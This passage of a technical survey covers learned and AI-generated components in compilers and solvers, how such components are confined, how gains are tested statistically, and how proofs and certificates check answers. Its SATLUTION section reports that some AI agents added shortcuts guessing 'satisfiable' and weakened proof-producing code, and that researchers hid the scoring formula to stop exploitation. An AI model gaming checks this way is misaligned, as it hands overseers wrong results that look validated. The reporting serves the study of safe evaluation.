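Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, went much further with SATLUTION. They gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude models the full source code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and let them change any of it. Each new version had to pass two rounds of checks before it could receive a score:

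1. It had to compile and solve 115 easy problems without crashing or giving a wrong answer.
2. On a larger set of problems with known answers, a program checked every solution against the clauses, and a separate proof checker confirmed every answer of "unsatisfiable".

The researchers then ran each accepted version on the 400 problems of the 2024 competition, using 800 computers at once. After 70 rounds, the three best solvers solved 344 to 347 of the 2025 competition's problems, which the search had not used. The winner of that competition solved 334 on the same machines.

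The checks caught eleven versions that crashed on some problems and four that gave wrong answers or invalid proofs. In an earlier trial of 20 rounds without written rules for the agents, seven versions failed and eight were much slower. Some agents had added shortcuts that guessed "satisfiable" and stopped early, and some had weakened the code that produces proofs. Yu and colleagues also withheld the competition's scoring formula for the first 33 rounds so that the agents wouldn't try to exploit it.

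*LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an SMT solver with no human-written code. SMT solvers extend SAT to theories such as arithmetic. This one covers a single theory, on which it solved nearly as many problems as leading solvers. The researchers tested it on large numbers of random inputs and had it write proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Producing the proofs was the hardest part, requiring a lot of human guidance and still failing on some problems.

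The organizers of the 2026 SAT Competition put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate categories, where they could win their own awards but not the regular prizes. The other rules were the same, so in the main track these solvers also had to supply certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers.

### What confines generated code

MLGO's network can only return a number, which the compiler can check. Generated code runs as part of the compiler or solver and can do anything that program can, including changing its memory, reading or deleting files, and running forever. In Magellan, the model can edit only the lines inside a marked block, but the block doesn't restrict what those lines do when they run.

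According to *Magellan*, running the legality checks first ensures that "the compiler's output is always correct" for any policy that integrates successfully. That is true only if the policy only inspects the program and returns an answer. LLVM lets the evolved function modify the call it is given, so one extra line could replace an argument of the call with zero. The compiler might then delete the code that computed the argument, making the program smaller but wrong. The size score would improve despite the error, because it is computed without running the program. Neither of the two policies printed in the paper does anything like this, but a person has to read them to know that.

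Whether the checks are inside the editable block also matters. In the printed speed policy, hand-written code outside the block first rejects forbidden and recursive calls, and the evolved function receives only the remaining calls. In the printed size policy, the block contains the whole decision function, including a test for "no inline" marks. The model could delete that test in the next round, even if the compiler relied on it.

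| System | What the model supplies | What protects correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Learning How to Cube | The name of a variable | The solver rejects invalid names, and every valid split is safe |
| Magellan | A decision function | Legality checks before the function runs, and review of the finished code |
| AI-PROPELLER | Layout constants and sorting code | Block order doesn't affect results if the tool keeps every block and adjusts the jumps |
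| AutoSAT | Up to nine functions | Debugging and test runs |
| SATLUTION | Changes anywhere in the solver | Checked solutions and proofs |
| LLM2SMT | The whole solver | Random tests, and proofs where the solver can produce them |

Only the first of these systems confines the model as tightly as MLGO confines its network. Engineers could confine generated code more tightly by giving it a copy of the relevant numbers and running it in a restricted language that can only calculate. Magellan's version with 38 numbers is a step in this direction, although its code is still unrestricted C++. It saved 4.27% instead of 5.23%, which gives a rough idea of how much such a restriction might reduce the savings.

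Certificates allow much more freedom to change the solver, because the proof checker can verify an answer regardless of how the solver reached it. Yu and colleagues could therefore let agents rewrite an entire solver, as long as the agents couldn't change the checker. But a certificate doesn't protect the computer that runs the solver or guarantee that the solver will finish. The compiler systems had no equivalent check on each compiled program, so they depended more on review and tests.

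### How readable the evolved code is

Magellan's size policy has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's hand-written rules. An engineer can work through it by hand. It inlines any function with fewer than 10 instructions, and any function with up to 150 instructions that the program uses only once. It also has generous limits for functions that don't write to memory.

For other functions, the policy compares a weighted instruction count with a threshold. Calls and jumps count as 3, memory accesses and some arithmetic as 2, and everything else as 1. The threshold starts at 25. It falls by 20 if the programmer or compiler has marked the function for small size, and by 5 if the function has more than five blocks. Each constant argument adds 10 to the threshold, and each argument of the expected type adds 7.

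Suppose a function marked for small size has six blocks and three arguments, one of them constant. The threshold is 25 − 20 − 5 + 10 + 3 × 7 = 31, so the policy inlines the function if its weighted count is 29. If none of the arguments were constant, the threshold would be 21 and the policy would not inline it. This decision is easier to trace than a neural network's.

Reading the code also exposes mistakes. *Magellan* presents the bonus for matching types as a sign that the compiler can simplify the code, but the bonus just increases with the number of arguments a function declares. LLVM requires the arguments of a direct call to have the declared types, so every declared argument adds 7 points and the penalties for mismatches never apply.

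The model also added a guard to keep the threshold from falling below zero, but it used an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can't be negative. With this type, 5 − 6 gives 4,294,967,295. The printed penalties are just small enough to avoid this, but raising the penalty for having many blocks from 5 to 6 would make the policy inline certain functions without arguments, however large they were.

The speed policy's penalty for recursive calls, which the tuner set to 22, has no effect because the hand-written checks have already rejected those calls. The policy also multiplies the threshold by 10 for "hot" calls. A call counts as hot if it runs more than an eighth as often as the function containing it, so even a call in a function that the program rarely runs can be hot.

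An engineer can find and fix such faults without retraining anything, so readable code restores much of what was lost with MLGO. Reading the code doesn't reveal why a limit of 150 instructions works better than 100; only measurements can show that. The team also warns that a short policy isn't necessarily easy to maintain, because it might grow if it had to balance size and speed, as LLVM's rules do.

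SATLUTION's code is much harder to follow. The agents had to record their reasons and changes in every round, but they added more than 10,000 lines to the original solvers. Yu and colleagues found the changes so entangled that they could hardly isolate the effect of any one.

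## Testing whether a learned component is an improvement

A guarantee holds whatever the component does, so it doesn't show how well the component chooses. To find out whether a component is better than the heuristic it replaces, developers have to compare runs of both versions, and they can easily mistake a lucky run for an improvement.

### Chess: Fishtest

Stockfish's developers test changes on Fishtest, a system that runs on volunteers' computers. According to the Stockfish project, each computer downloads the source code for the current and changed versions of the engine, compiles both, plays a batch of games between them and uploads the results. A server adds up the results and stops the test when they are statistically clear. It also checks for computers whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

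In the match that Stockfish published in August 2020, the version with the first neural network played 60,000 games against the version with the hand-written evaluation. It won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. A draw counts as half a win, so its score was:

s = (24,193 + ½ × 27,264) / 60,000 = 0.630

The Elo difference follows from the score:

400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)) = 400 × log₁₀(0.630 / 0.370) ≈ 93

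The margin of error was 2.1 Elo, which is small next to a gain of 93, but most changes gain much less. For Stockfish 15, the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept about 200, which together gained 36 Elo, or less than 0.2 each on average.

### When to stop a test

To avoid playing more games than necessary, Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that a change gains nothing and that it gains 2 points. As the results come in, the server computes how much better the second hypothesis explains them:

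Λ = P(results if the change gains 2 points) / P(results if it gains nothing)

The change passes when the natural logarithm of Λ reaches 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94. Until then, the games continue.

These limits come from the error rates that the developers accept. Let α be the chance of passing a change that gains nothing and β the chance of failing one that gains 2 points, both 5%. Suppose a change passes as soon as Λ reaches some number A. Every series of games that ends in a pass is then at least A times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. The total chance of passing must therefore be at least A times as high too:

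1 − β ≥ A × α, so A ≤ 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

Setting A to 19 gives error rates very close to 5%, because Λ changes so little with each game that it barely overshoots the limit. By the same argument, the limit for failing is 1/19. The logarithms of the two limits are 2.94 and −2.94.

Fishtest also needs fewer games because it plays them in pairs, with the engines swapping colors. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, it analyzes the five possible scores of a pair, from two losses to two wins. If a pair's opening strongly favors White, two equal engines will often win one game each. Those games would look like random variation if counted separately, but together they count as a tie.

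### A network that failed one test and passed the next

In February 2026, Stockfish's developers doubled the size of the network's second layer from 16 outputs to 32. The note that Stockfish (2026) published with the change gives these results:

| Test | Games | Wins | Losses | Draws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short games | 189,184 | 49,649 | 49,635 | 89,900 | Failed |
| Long games | 37,902 | 9,833 | 9,509 | 18,560 | Passed |
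| Very long games, several processor threads | 20,576 | 5,455 | 5,191 | 9,930 | Passed |

A short game gives each engine 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and a long game gives it six times as much. In the short games, the new network won only 14 more than it lost. A good approximation shows why this was a failure:

log Λ ≈ N × (s₁ − s₀) × (2s − s₀ − s₁) / (2σ²)

Here N is the number of pairs, s is the actual score, s₀ and s₁ are the scores expected under the two hypotheses, and σ² is the variance of the pairs' scores. The result is negative whenever s is below the midpoint of s₀ and s₁. Fishtest measures gains in normalized Elo, which accounts for how much results vary. In this test, a gain of 2 points meant a score of 0.50151 instead of 0.5. The actual score was 0.50004 and the variance was 0.0343, so 94,592 pairs give about −2.98, just past the limit.

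A fixed-length test with the same error rates would have needed about 326,000 games. A sequential test needs about 160,000 on average if either hypothesis is exactly true. Without pairing, both figures would nearly double.

A change normally has to pass a test with short games before it is tested in long ones. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* allows exceptions for changes that are likely to do better with more time. This network was a good candidate because its larger layer evaluates positions more accurately but takes longer. In Stockfish's measurements, lost speed also reduced Elo less in long games than in short ones. In short games the added accuracy and lost speed canceled out, so the failed test showed neither a useful gain nor a loss. In long games the network scored 50.4%, a lead of about 3 Elo. That result is relevant to people who use Stockfish for analysis, since they usually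 give it more time than a short game does.

Developers can measure the effect of a network's evaluation separately from that of its speed by giving each engine a budget of positions instead of seconds, so that a slower network is not penalized. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records such a test for a later network. With a time limit, the network failed a short-game test meant only to check that a change doesn't weaken the engine, with 97,403 wins and 98,082 losses. With a budget of positions, it passed after 22,812 games, with 6,130 wins and 5,891 losses. Its evaluation was better, but in short games its lower speed slightly outweighed that improvement. The developers adopted it after it also passed two tests with very long games.

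### Lucky passes

An error rate of 5% is high when developers test thousands of changes. If all 13,000 changes tested for Stockfish 15 had been worthless, about 650 would have passed a single test at that rate by luck. Requiring changes to pass a second test reduces that number to about 30.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a worthless change will pass by chance. If someone tries five worthless versions of an idea, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes the first stage. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* therefore sets a general limit of four or five tries per idea. It also warns that Elo estimates for successful changes are too high on average, because lucky changes are more likely to pass. The estimated gains of individual changes usually add up to more than the engine's total improvement. Changes can also work better with the openings used for testing than with others.

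### Solvers: averages and failures

Solver developers usually measure running time, but they have to decide how to count problems that a solver doesn't finish. The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, a penalized running time that counts each unsolved problem as twice the time limit.

Suppose there are ten problems, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. Solver A solves nine of them in 100 seconds each and fails on the tenth. Solver B solves all ten in 1,000 seconds each.

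| How to count A's failure | A's average, seconds | B's average, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 100 | 1,000 |
| Count the time limit | 590 | 1,000 |
| Count twice the limit (PAR-2) | 1,090 | 1,000 |

The penalty for failing to solve a problem within the time limit can determine which solver wins. *MILP-Evo* (2026), which uses a language model to write parts of an integer-programming solver, scores each failure as the time limit, while the SAT Competition scores it as twice the limit.

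With an ordinary average, a few slow problems can outweigh all the rest. Integer-programming researchers often use the shifted geometric mean instead:

(t₁ + s)^(1/n) × … × (tₙ + s)^(1/n) − s

The t's are the times for n problems, and s is a fixed shift, such as 10 seconds. Suppose a new rule slows one problem from 1 second to 2 and speeds up another from 1,000 seconds to 500. The ordinary average falls by about half, from 500.5 to 251. The plain geometric mean stays at 31.6, because doubling one time cancels halving the other. With a shift of 10 seconds, the geometric mean falls from 95 to 68. The shift keeps differences of a second or so from counting as much as differences of several minutes.

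Because any single average loses information, Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, proposed plotting the share of problems that each solver finishes within a given multiple of the best time for that problem. In the example with ten problems, A is the fastest on 90% and B on 10%. Within ten times the best time, A still solves 90%, but B solves all of them. B is therefore the better choice for someone who needs an answer every time.

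*LLM4Branch* (2026) cautions that node counts can also mislead when many runs reach the time limit. With a one-hour limit, a solver using a slow rule that handles one node a second will stop after 3,600 nodes. With a faster rule, it might get through 360,000 and look worse on node count.

### The same solver, a hundred times

Even with a good measure, a single run can be misleading. Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026), in *When Solvers Get Moody*, ran SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 integer programs. Only the random seed and the order of the variables and constraints changed between runs, and neither affects the answer. On one problem, most runs took well under a minute, but 11 reached the four-hour limit. The number of nodes ranged from 2,837 to nearly 3.8 million.

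One cause is that several branching candidates often have the same score. The order of the variables then determines which one the solver picks, and a different pick can lead to a quite different search.

Comparing SCIP with itself on that problem, with one run for each side, would give a 20% chance that exactly one run reached the limit. A new branching rule that changed nothing important could therefore seem hundreds of times faster. Five runs are better than one, but there is still a 56% chance that none would reach the limit, so researchers need many problems as well as several seeds.

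Another problem had no known proof of optimality when Adegbindin and colleagues began. Two of their 100 runs produced a proof, one in about two minutes and the other in almost three hours. If the two-minute run had used a learned rule, it would have been easy to credit the rule with the proof.

### Fitting a method to the benchmark

Researchers can also fit a method to a set of test problems without intending to. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a branching rule, none really faster than the old one, and reports the best. If random variation changes the total solving time by about 2%, the best of the 20 will look almost 4% faster on average. To avoid this, the team has to choose a version using one set of problems and then test it once on another.

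A whole field can have the same problem if it keeps using the same tests. MILP-Evo uses the four problem families that Gasse and colleagues used in 2019, and *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) uses three of them. If researchers mostly publish methods that do well on these families, published methods will gradually become specialized to these families. Testing on new problems from the same generator doesn't help much. *A Distance Metric for Mixed Integer Programming Instances* (2025) observes that researchers usually test learned methods on larger problems of the same type, not on problems with a different structure.

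The choice of test problems can also favor a particular solver. *Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) tests on 66 problems from public collections. Earlier researchers had selected them by running SCIP 6.0.1 and keeping only those where it made enough progress in two hours. Reusing the set makes results comparable with earlier ones, but the set excludes problems that were too hard for that version. The experiments also ran on SCIP 6.0.1, although the paper and the report on SCIP 10 both date from November 2025. A learned rule that beats an old version may only provide improvements that the current version already has.

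### Compilers: noisy clocks and unfamiliar programs

The speed of a compiled program, unlike its size, varies from run to run with temperature, other software and the state of the processor's caches. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a margin of error of:

1.96 × σ × √(2/n)

If σ is 1% and the real gain is 0.5%, each version needs 31 runs just to make the margin of error as small as the gain. If σ is 0.03%, about what AI-PROPELLER achieved, one run of each would be enough.

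Repeating a measurement removes only random noise. Stockfish's developers face the same difficulty when they try to make the engine's code faster. Their guidelines say that a speedup on one machine is sometimes a slowdown on another, and recommend counting processor instructions and cycles as well as seconds, and confirming any gain on different machines.

A learned compiler policy can adapt to the programs it trained on, so the best evidence comes from held-out programs, which were not used to train or choose the policy. Results should also be reported for each program, because a combined figure can hide a program that got worse. For example, the MLGO policy without embeddings reduced the total machine code size of four programs by 1.2% but made one of them larger.

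### A checklist, applied to SATLUTION

Anyone reading about a gain from a learned component can check four things:

1. The baseline is a strong, current program that ran on the same machines.
2. The time includes everything the component needs, such as network calls, on hardware that users have.
3. The test covers families of problems that had no influence on training or selection.
4. The results include failures and slowdowns as well as averages, preferably over several seeds.

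SATLUTION, the system in which agents rewrote whole SAT solvers, is a good test case. Its best solver solved 347 of the 2025 SAT Competition's problems, while the competition's winner solved 334.

Yu and colleagues compared SATLUTION with a strong baseline, the top two solvers of 2025, which they ran on their own machines. Both solved more problems there than in the official results. If the team had used the winner's official count, SATLUTION's lead would have seemed to be 20 problems instead of 13. The change of machines also reduced the gap between the top two from 6 to 3, so a lead of 13 is probably too large for hardware alone to explain. The baseline is now a year old, however. The 2026 winner solved 276 problems (KIT, 2026), but that year's problems were different, so that count isn't comparable with the 2025 results.

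The running times include all the computation needed to use the finished solver, because it makes no calls to a language model. They exclude the extensive development work, which users don't have to repeat.

The agents received feedback only from the 2024 problems, so the 2025 collection is a proper held-out test, though not all of its problems are new. According to SAT Competition, it contained 184 new submissions, 116 unused older ones and 100 problems from an earlier anniversary collection. A lead on the new submissions would be the most convincing evidence of an improvement.

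SATLUTION does less well on the fourth check. Its PAR-2 scores were better on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems, so the gain isn't confined to one kind of answer. But a net lead of 13 could mean that it solved 19 problems the winner couldn't and failed on 6 the winner solved, or that it solved 57 and failed on 44. A 19-to-6 split would be hard to explain by luck, while a 57-to-44 split could easily be chance. The 57-to-44 split would also mean that many users who switched solvers would lose answers, so a company should run both solvers on its own problems before switching.

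## Checking answers with proofs and certificates

The argument for confining a learned component assumes that the classical code around it has no bugs. If the code that performs inlining is faulty, the compiled program can be wrong however well the policy chose which calls to inline. Real compilers and solvers have such bugs. One remedy is to have the compiler or solver produce a certificate, a record that lets a separate, simpler program confirm its answer.

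### Bugs in the hand-written code

Csmith is a testing tool that writes random C programs. Its developers compile each program with several compilers and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong, so nobody has to know the right result in advance. By 2011 the developers had found bugs in every compiler they tested and reported 325 in total, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the other big open-source compiler. Some bugs made the compiler crash, and others were miscompilations, in which the compiler finishes normally but produces a program that computes the wrong result. Eleven of the miscompilation bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even with optimization turned off.

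GCC and LLVM both improved, and between LLVM 2.4 and 2.8 the share of Csmith's tests that exposed a miscompilation fell from 7.5% to 0.0002%. But newer tools still find bugs. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 from a 72-hour campaign, split almost evenly between GCC and LLVM. Most were crashes or failed internal checks, which a user would notice. In one, GCC's register allocator used memory that the compiler had already freed. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) traced a miscompilation to code that had been in GCC since at least 2006.

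Solvers for logical problems also give wrong answers. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes defects in five of them, including z3, a widely used SMT solver. In one test, z3 had to decide whether a set could contain 0, contain no elements other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and have four elements in its union with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but z3 answered "unsatisfiable".

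Integer-programming solvers have a further weakness, because nearly all of them use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results slightly. To cope with the rounding, they accept small violations of the rules. Suppose the workshop has to rent a machine for 500 before it can make any cabinets. Someone might write this as

cabinets ≤ 10,000,000 × machine

where "machine" is 1 if the workshop rents it and 0 if not. The relaxation can then make 4 cabinets with "machine" at 0.0000004. A solver that treats anything within 0.000001 of a whole number as whole would accept this as 0 and report a plan that makes 4 cabinets and pays almost no rent.

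Errors that developers notice are rare. When SCIP's developers compared versions 9 and 10 on 1,047 runs of linear problems, they excluded only one for numerically inconsistent results. But two versions can return the same wrong answer, and *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* notes that floating-point solvers can't rule out accumulated rounding errors.

### Whether learned choices expose more bugs

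A learned component might use the shell in ways that the shell's developers never tested. The best evidence of this comes from programs that tune a solver's settings automatically. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) describes tuning the SAT solver Glucose for speed in 2012. The tuning quickly found settings with which Glucose seemed to beat every other solver on a set of industrial problems. Glucose's developers then discovered that these settings triggered a bug that made it report some satisfiable problems as unsatisfiable.

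Eggensperger and colleagues found that tuning for speed tends to uncover such bugs, because a faulty shortcut often saves time. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find them all, because a solver can have too many combinations of settings to test. Riss, another SAT solver, had 214 settings and about 10⁸⁶ combinations, and most users never change the defaults.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers*, had AI agents tune the solver cvc5. In 6,661 runs, cvc5 answered "satisfiable" but gave values that didn't satisfy the problem. The failures clustered around a few combinations of options. A separate program checked the values, so the researchers never accepted settings for a group of problems if those settings had given a wrong answer on any problem in the group.

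Compilers have a similar problem with the order of their passes. *Compiler Phase Ordering as an Orthogonal Approach for Reducing Energy Consumption* (2018) tried 1,000 random sequences of 128 LLVM passes, and some failed to produce valid programs. *CompilerGym* (2021), a toolkit for learning such orders, runs the compiler in a separate process so that a crash doesn't end the training.

Choosing which calls to inline or which variable to branch on is less risky than changing settings or pass orders. Hand-written rules also inline some calls and leave others, so the code for both outcomes is used constantly. A learned policy could still produce unusual combinations, such as very large functions that later passes rarely process. It is unclear whether learned choices expose more bugs, because there seems to be no published comparison of how often a compiler or solver fails with a learned policy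 and with the rules it replaced.

### SAT: checking a proof clause by clause

A "satisfiable" answer is easy to check. The solver prints a value for each variable, and a short program checks that these values make every clause true. An "unsatisfiable" answer needs a proof, because there are usually too many combinations of values to try.

The dress code from the first section becomes impossible to follow if "a tie, or no shirt" replaces its last clause, "a tie, a shirt or a hat". In a new order, the clauses are then:

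1. a tie or a shirt
2. a tie, or no shirt
3. no tie, or a shirt
4. no tie, or no shirt

A proof is a list of further clauses that ends with the empty clause, which has no conditions and is therefore always false. The checker tests each new clause by reverse unit propagation. It assumes the clause is false, propagates as a solver would, and accepts the clause if this leads to a conflict.

| New clause | Assumption | What the checker does |
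|---|---|---|
| 5. a tie | No tie | Clause 1 forces a shirt, which makes clause 2 false |
| 6. (empty) | None | Clause 5 forces a tie, clause 3 forces a shirt, and clause 4 is then false |

Both steps end in a conflict, so the four original clauses can't all be true. The check involves no guessing and doesn't depend on why the solver tried "no tie". A solver with a learned branching rule therefore needs no special checker.

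The clauses a solver learns from conflicts pass this test, so the solver can produce most of the proof by writing each clause to a file as it learns it. It also records which clauses it deletes, so the checker doesn't have to search through them. This is the basis of the DRAT format. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (Baek, Carneiro and Heule, 2021) reports that DRAT had been the only proof format in SAT competitions since 2014. Older formats recorded every resolution step and could produce impractically large files.

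DRAT also allows some clauses that don't follow from the others. A clause C can be added if it contains a condition p such that, for every existing clause D containing "not p", joining C and D without D's "not p" gives a clause that passes reverse unit propagation. The original dress code has "a tie, a shirt or a hat" in place of clause 2 above, and none of its clauses forbids a hat, so the solver can add the clause "a hat". This clause doesn't follow from the rules, because someone wearing a shirt but no tie or hat meets them. But anyone who meets the rules without a hat can put one on and still meet them, so adding the clause can't make a satisfiable problem unsatisfiable.

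A DRAT checker has to search for the clauses to use for propagation. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) notes that this takes at most cubic time in the size of the proof, but the proof can be enormous. The paper's proof that certain colorings of the whole numbers are impossible takes up almost 200 terabytes.

The LRAT format saves the checker this search by listing the clauses to use, in order. In the example, step 5 comes with the hint "1, 2" and step 6 with "5, 3, 4". *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced the format and uses a fast, unverified program to add the hints to a DRAT proof. A mechanically verified checker then follows them. If the hints are wrong, the checker may reject a valid proof, but it still won't accept an invalid one.

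Philipp tested a verified LRAT checker, written by AI agents, on 206 proofs totaling 21 gigabytes, the largest of which was 4.6 gigabytes. On one processor thread, it was as fast as the best unverified checker, and with eight threads it took 38% as long, so verification doesn't have to make checking slow.

Unverified checkers also have bugs. Philipp found that drat-trim, a standard DRAT checker, reads a number with a leading zero as octal, so it interprets "−010" as −8. If a formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, with the second requirement written as "−010", drat-trim treats the two requirements as contradictory and accepts a one-line proof that the formula is unsatisfiable.

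A valid proof can also be about the wrong problem. Sundance, a recent SMT solver, ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions. It could therefore find a contradiction involving a withdrawn condition and produce a correct proof of it. Philipp's LRAT checker accepted that proof because it received Sundance's version of the problem rather than the user's. The checker has to read the original input itself to catch this kind of error.

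### Integer programming: proving the bound

Checking that a plan meets the constraints is simple arithmetic, but proving that no plan is better takes more work. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced the VIPR format, which records the problem, the best plan and a list of inequalities that prove a bound on how good any plan can be. Each inequality must follow from earlier ones by adding multiples of inequalities together, by rounding, or by combining the two sides of a split.

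The workshop problem needs all three. With c cabinets and d desks, the profit is 5c + 4d, and a proof that it can't exceed 20 looks like this:

| Line | Inequality | Reason | Depends on assuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6c + 4d ≤ 24 | Labour | – |
| 2 | c + 2d ≤ 6 | Wood | – |
| 3 | d ≤ 1 | One side of the split | d ≤ 1 |
| 4 | d ≥ 2 | Other side of the split | d ≥ 2 |
| 5 | 5c + 4d ≤ 20⅔ | ⅚ × line 1 + ⅔ × line 3 | d ≤ 1 |
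| 6 | 5c + 4d ≤ 20 | The left side is a whole number, so round down | d ≤ 1 |
| 7 | 5c + 4d ≤ 18 | 5 × line 2 − 6 × line 4 | d ≥ 2 |
| 8 | 5c + 4d ≤ 20 | Lines 6 and 7 cover every whole number d | – |

The plan with 4 cabinets and no desks earns exactly 20, so it is optimal. The checker only has to multiply, add, round and check that the two sides of each split leave no gap. It uses exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors.

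The solver has to supply bounds that are exactly true, which an ordinary floating-point solver can't guarantee. SCIP 10 therefore has an exact mode, which still uses floating-point arithmetic for much of the work but rounds each result in the safe direction. For a profit limit of 20⅔, it could use 20.667 but not 20.666. The rounded bound is slightly weaker but still true. When a safe bound isn't good enough or the solver can't find one, SCIP solves the relaxation in exact fractions.

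In exact mode, SCIP runs strong branching in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and uses the results only to choose a variable, not to tighten any bound. A learned branching rule could work the same way. SCIP runs only components that their developers have marked as safe for exact mode, and currently only one branching rule is marked.

The SCIP report compares three versions on 350 runs from a public benchmark, all of which at least one version solved within two hours.

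| Version | Runs solved | Average time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mode | 161 | 2,731 |
| Floating-point, with the same features as exact mode | 235 | 1,059 |
| Floating-point, with all features | 342 | 255 |

Exact mode was about 11 times slower than normal SCIP. Much of the slowdown comes from features that exact mode doesn't yet support. On runs that all three versions solved, exact mode took 3.6 times as long as the floating-point version with the same features.

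Writing and checking the certificate takes extra time, though no more than solving does, according to the report. *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) also found that checking took much less time than solving. File size can be a problem. In the original VIPR paper's tests, some runs stopped because the certificate reached a limit of 10 gigabytes. SCIP keeps files smaller by recording a cut's derivation only if it adds the cut to the relaxation, as *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) explains.

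The certificate also has gaps. SCIP simplifies the problem before it starts branching, and VIPR can't yet express these simplifications, so the certificate proves the bound only for the simplified problem. SCIP does check the final plan against the original problem. More generally, *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) points out that a VIPR check covers only the problem written in the certificate file.

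*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) constructed an invalid certificate that VIPR's original checker accepted. For another certificate, the checker printed that it had successfully checked a solution, although the certificate contained none and the problem had no solution. A formally verified checker now exists.

When every variable is 0 or 1 and every coefficient is a whole number, solvers can use pseudo-Boolean proof logging instead. Its proofs consist mainly of adding, multiplying and dividing inequalities, with rounding after a division. They can be far shorter than proofs that use clauses. In the pigeonhole problem with 3 pigeons and 2 holes, adding the inequalities for the pigeons shows that at least 3 pigeons are in holes, and adding those for the holes shows that at most 2 are. The same short proof works for any number of pigeons, whereas resolution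 proofs grow exponentially. According to the SCIP report, the simplification step can also be certified separately for these 0-or-1 problems.

### Compilers: one proof for all programs or one check for each

Lopes and Regehr, in *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, describe two ways to make compilers more trustworthy. Developers can write a new compiler designed to be proved correct, or keep an existing one such as LLVM and settle for weaker checks.

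CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, takes the first approach. Its developers proved mechanically that its main stages preserve the behavior of any program they translate. Csmith's developers spent six years of processor time testing it and found none of the optimization errors they had found in every other compiler they tested. They did find six miscompilations in a part of the front end that the proof didn't cover at the time. They also found that CompCert's model of one processor didn't limit the size of a number that had to fit into 16 bits. This error did no harm because the next tool in the chain rejected the resulting code.

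CompCert's proof doesn't guarantee that the compiler will finish compiling a program. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, someone who worked on CompCert recalls that Csmith exposed several missing cases where the compiler stopped with an internal error. The comment also says the proof for inlining was hard to write but rests on one general property that covers every case. A proof like this can hold whichever calls the compiler inlines, so a learned policy could choose them without weakening the proof.

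The disadvantage is that every new optimization needs its own proof, though some of this work can be automated. A conference abstract published by LLVM (2026) describes a mechanically verified version of the compiler stage that chooses processor instructions. Programs compiled with it needed an estimated 11.9% more processor cycles than those compiled with LLVM's own version.

Translation validation checks the result of each transformation instead of proving the compiler correct. Alive2, a tool for LLVM, compares a function before and after optimization. It turns both versions into logical formulas and uses the Z3 solver to search for an input on which the new version does something the old one didn't allow. If no such input exists, the transformation was correct for that function.

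The two functions don't have to be equivalent. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that compilers often change a program's meaning in permitted ways. For example, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined in C, so a compiler may replace "x + 1 > x" with "true" when x is signed. The same replacement would be wrong for unsigned integers, because adding 1 to the largest value gives 0. For 8-bit unsigned integers, Alive2 would report the counterexample x = 255.

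Alive2 found 47 new bugs when its developers ran it on LLVM's own test programs. *Targeted Testing of Compiler Optimizations via Grammar-Level Composition Styles* (2025) used Alive2 to check the results of random testing and found miscompilations in eight LLVM optimizations.

Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) limited Alive2's time, its memory and the number of loop iterations it examines to keep it fully automatic, so it can miss an error that appears only in a later iteration. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alive2 can check a rule only for particular number sizes, such as 32 bits, and that it failed to finish on 10 of 30 valid loop-free transformations. The paper's system, in which a language model writes proofs for a mechanical checker, handled all 30.

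Alive2 can't check the two LLVM operations that Google's learned policies control, inlining and register allocation. According to its documentation, Alive2 doesn't support transformations involving more than one function, which rules out inlining. Register allocation happens at a later stage than the intermediate code that Alive2 examines. Alive2 can check many of the optimizations that run after inlining, but for inlining and register allocation themselves, LLVM's users still rely on testing and on the quality of the hand-written code.

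Where translation validation works, a learned component can propose new code instead of just choosing among permitted options. In *Iago*, Mukherjee and Regehr have a language model suggest shorter replacements for sequences of instructions and use Alive2 to check them. The model often got details wrong, and showing it counterexamples didn't help. Keeping the general form of the suggestion and letting a solver fill in the constants worked better. About 36% of the optimizations the system found were ones an earlier exhaustive search tool had missed, though the system found 7% fewer in total. A bad suggestion wastes time but doesn't get into the program unless the check itself is faulty.

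### Chess: mates and tablebases

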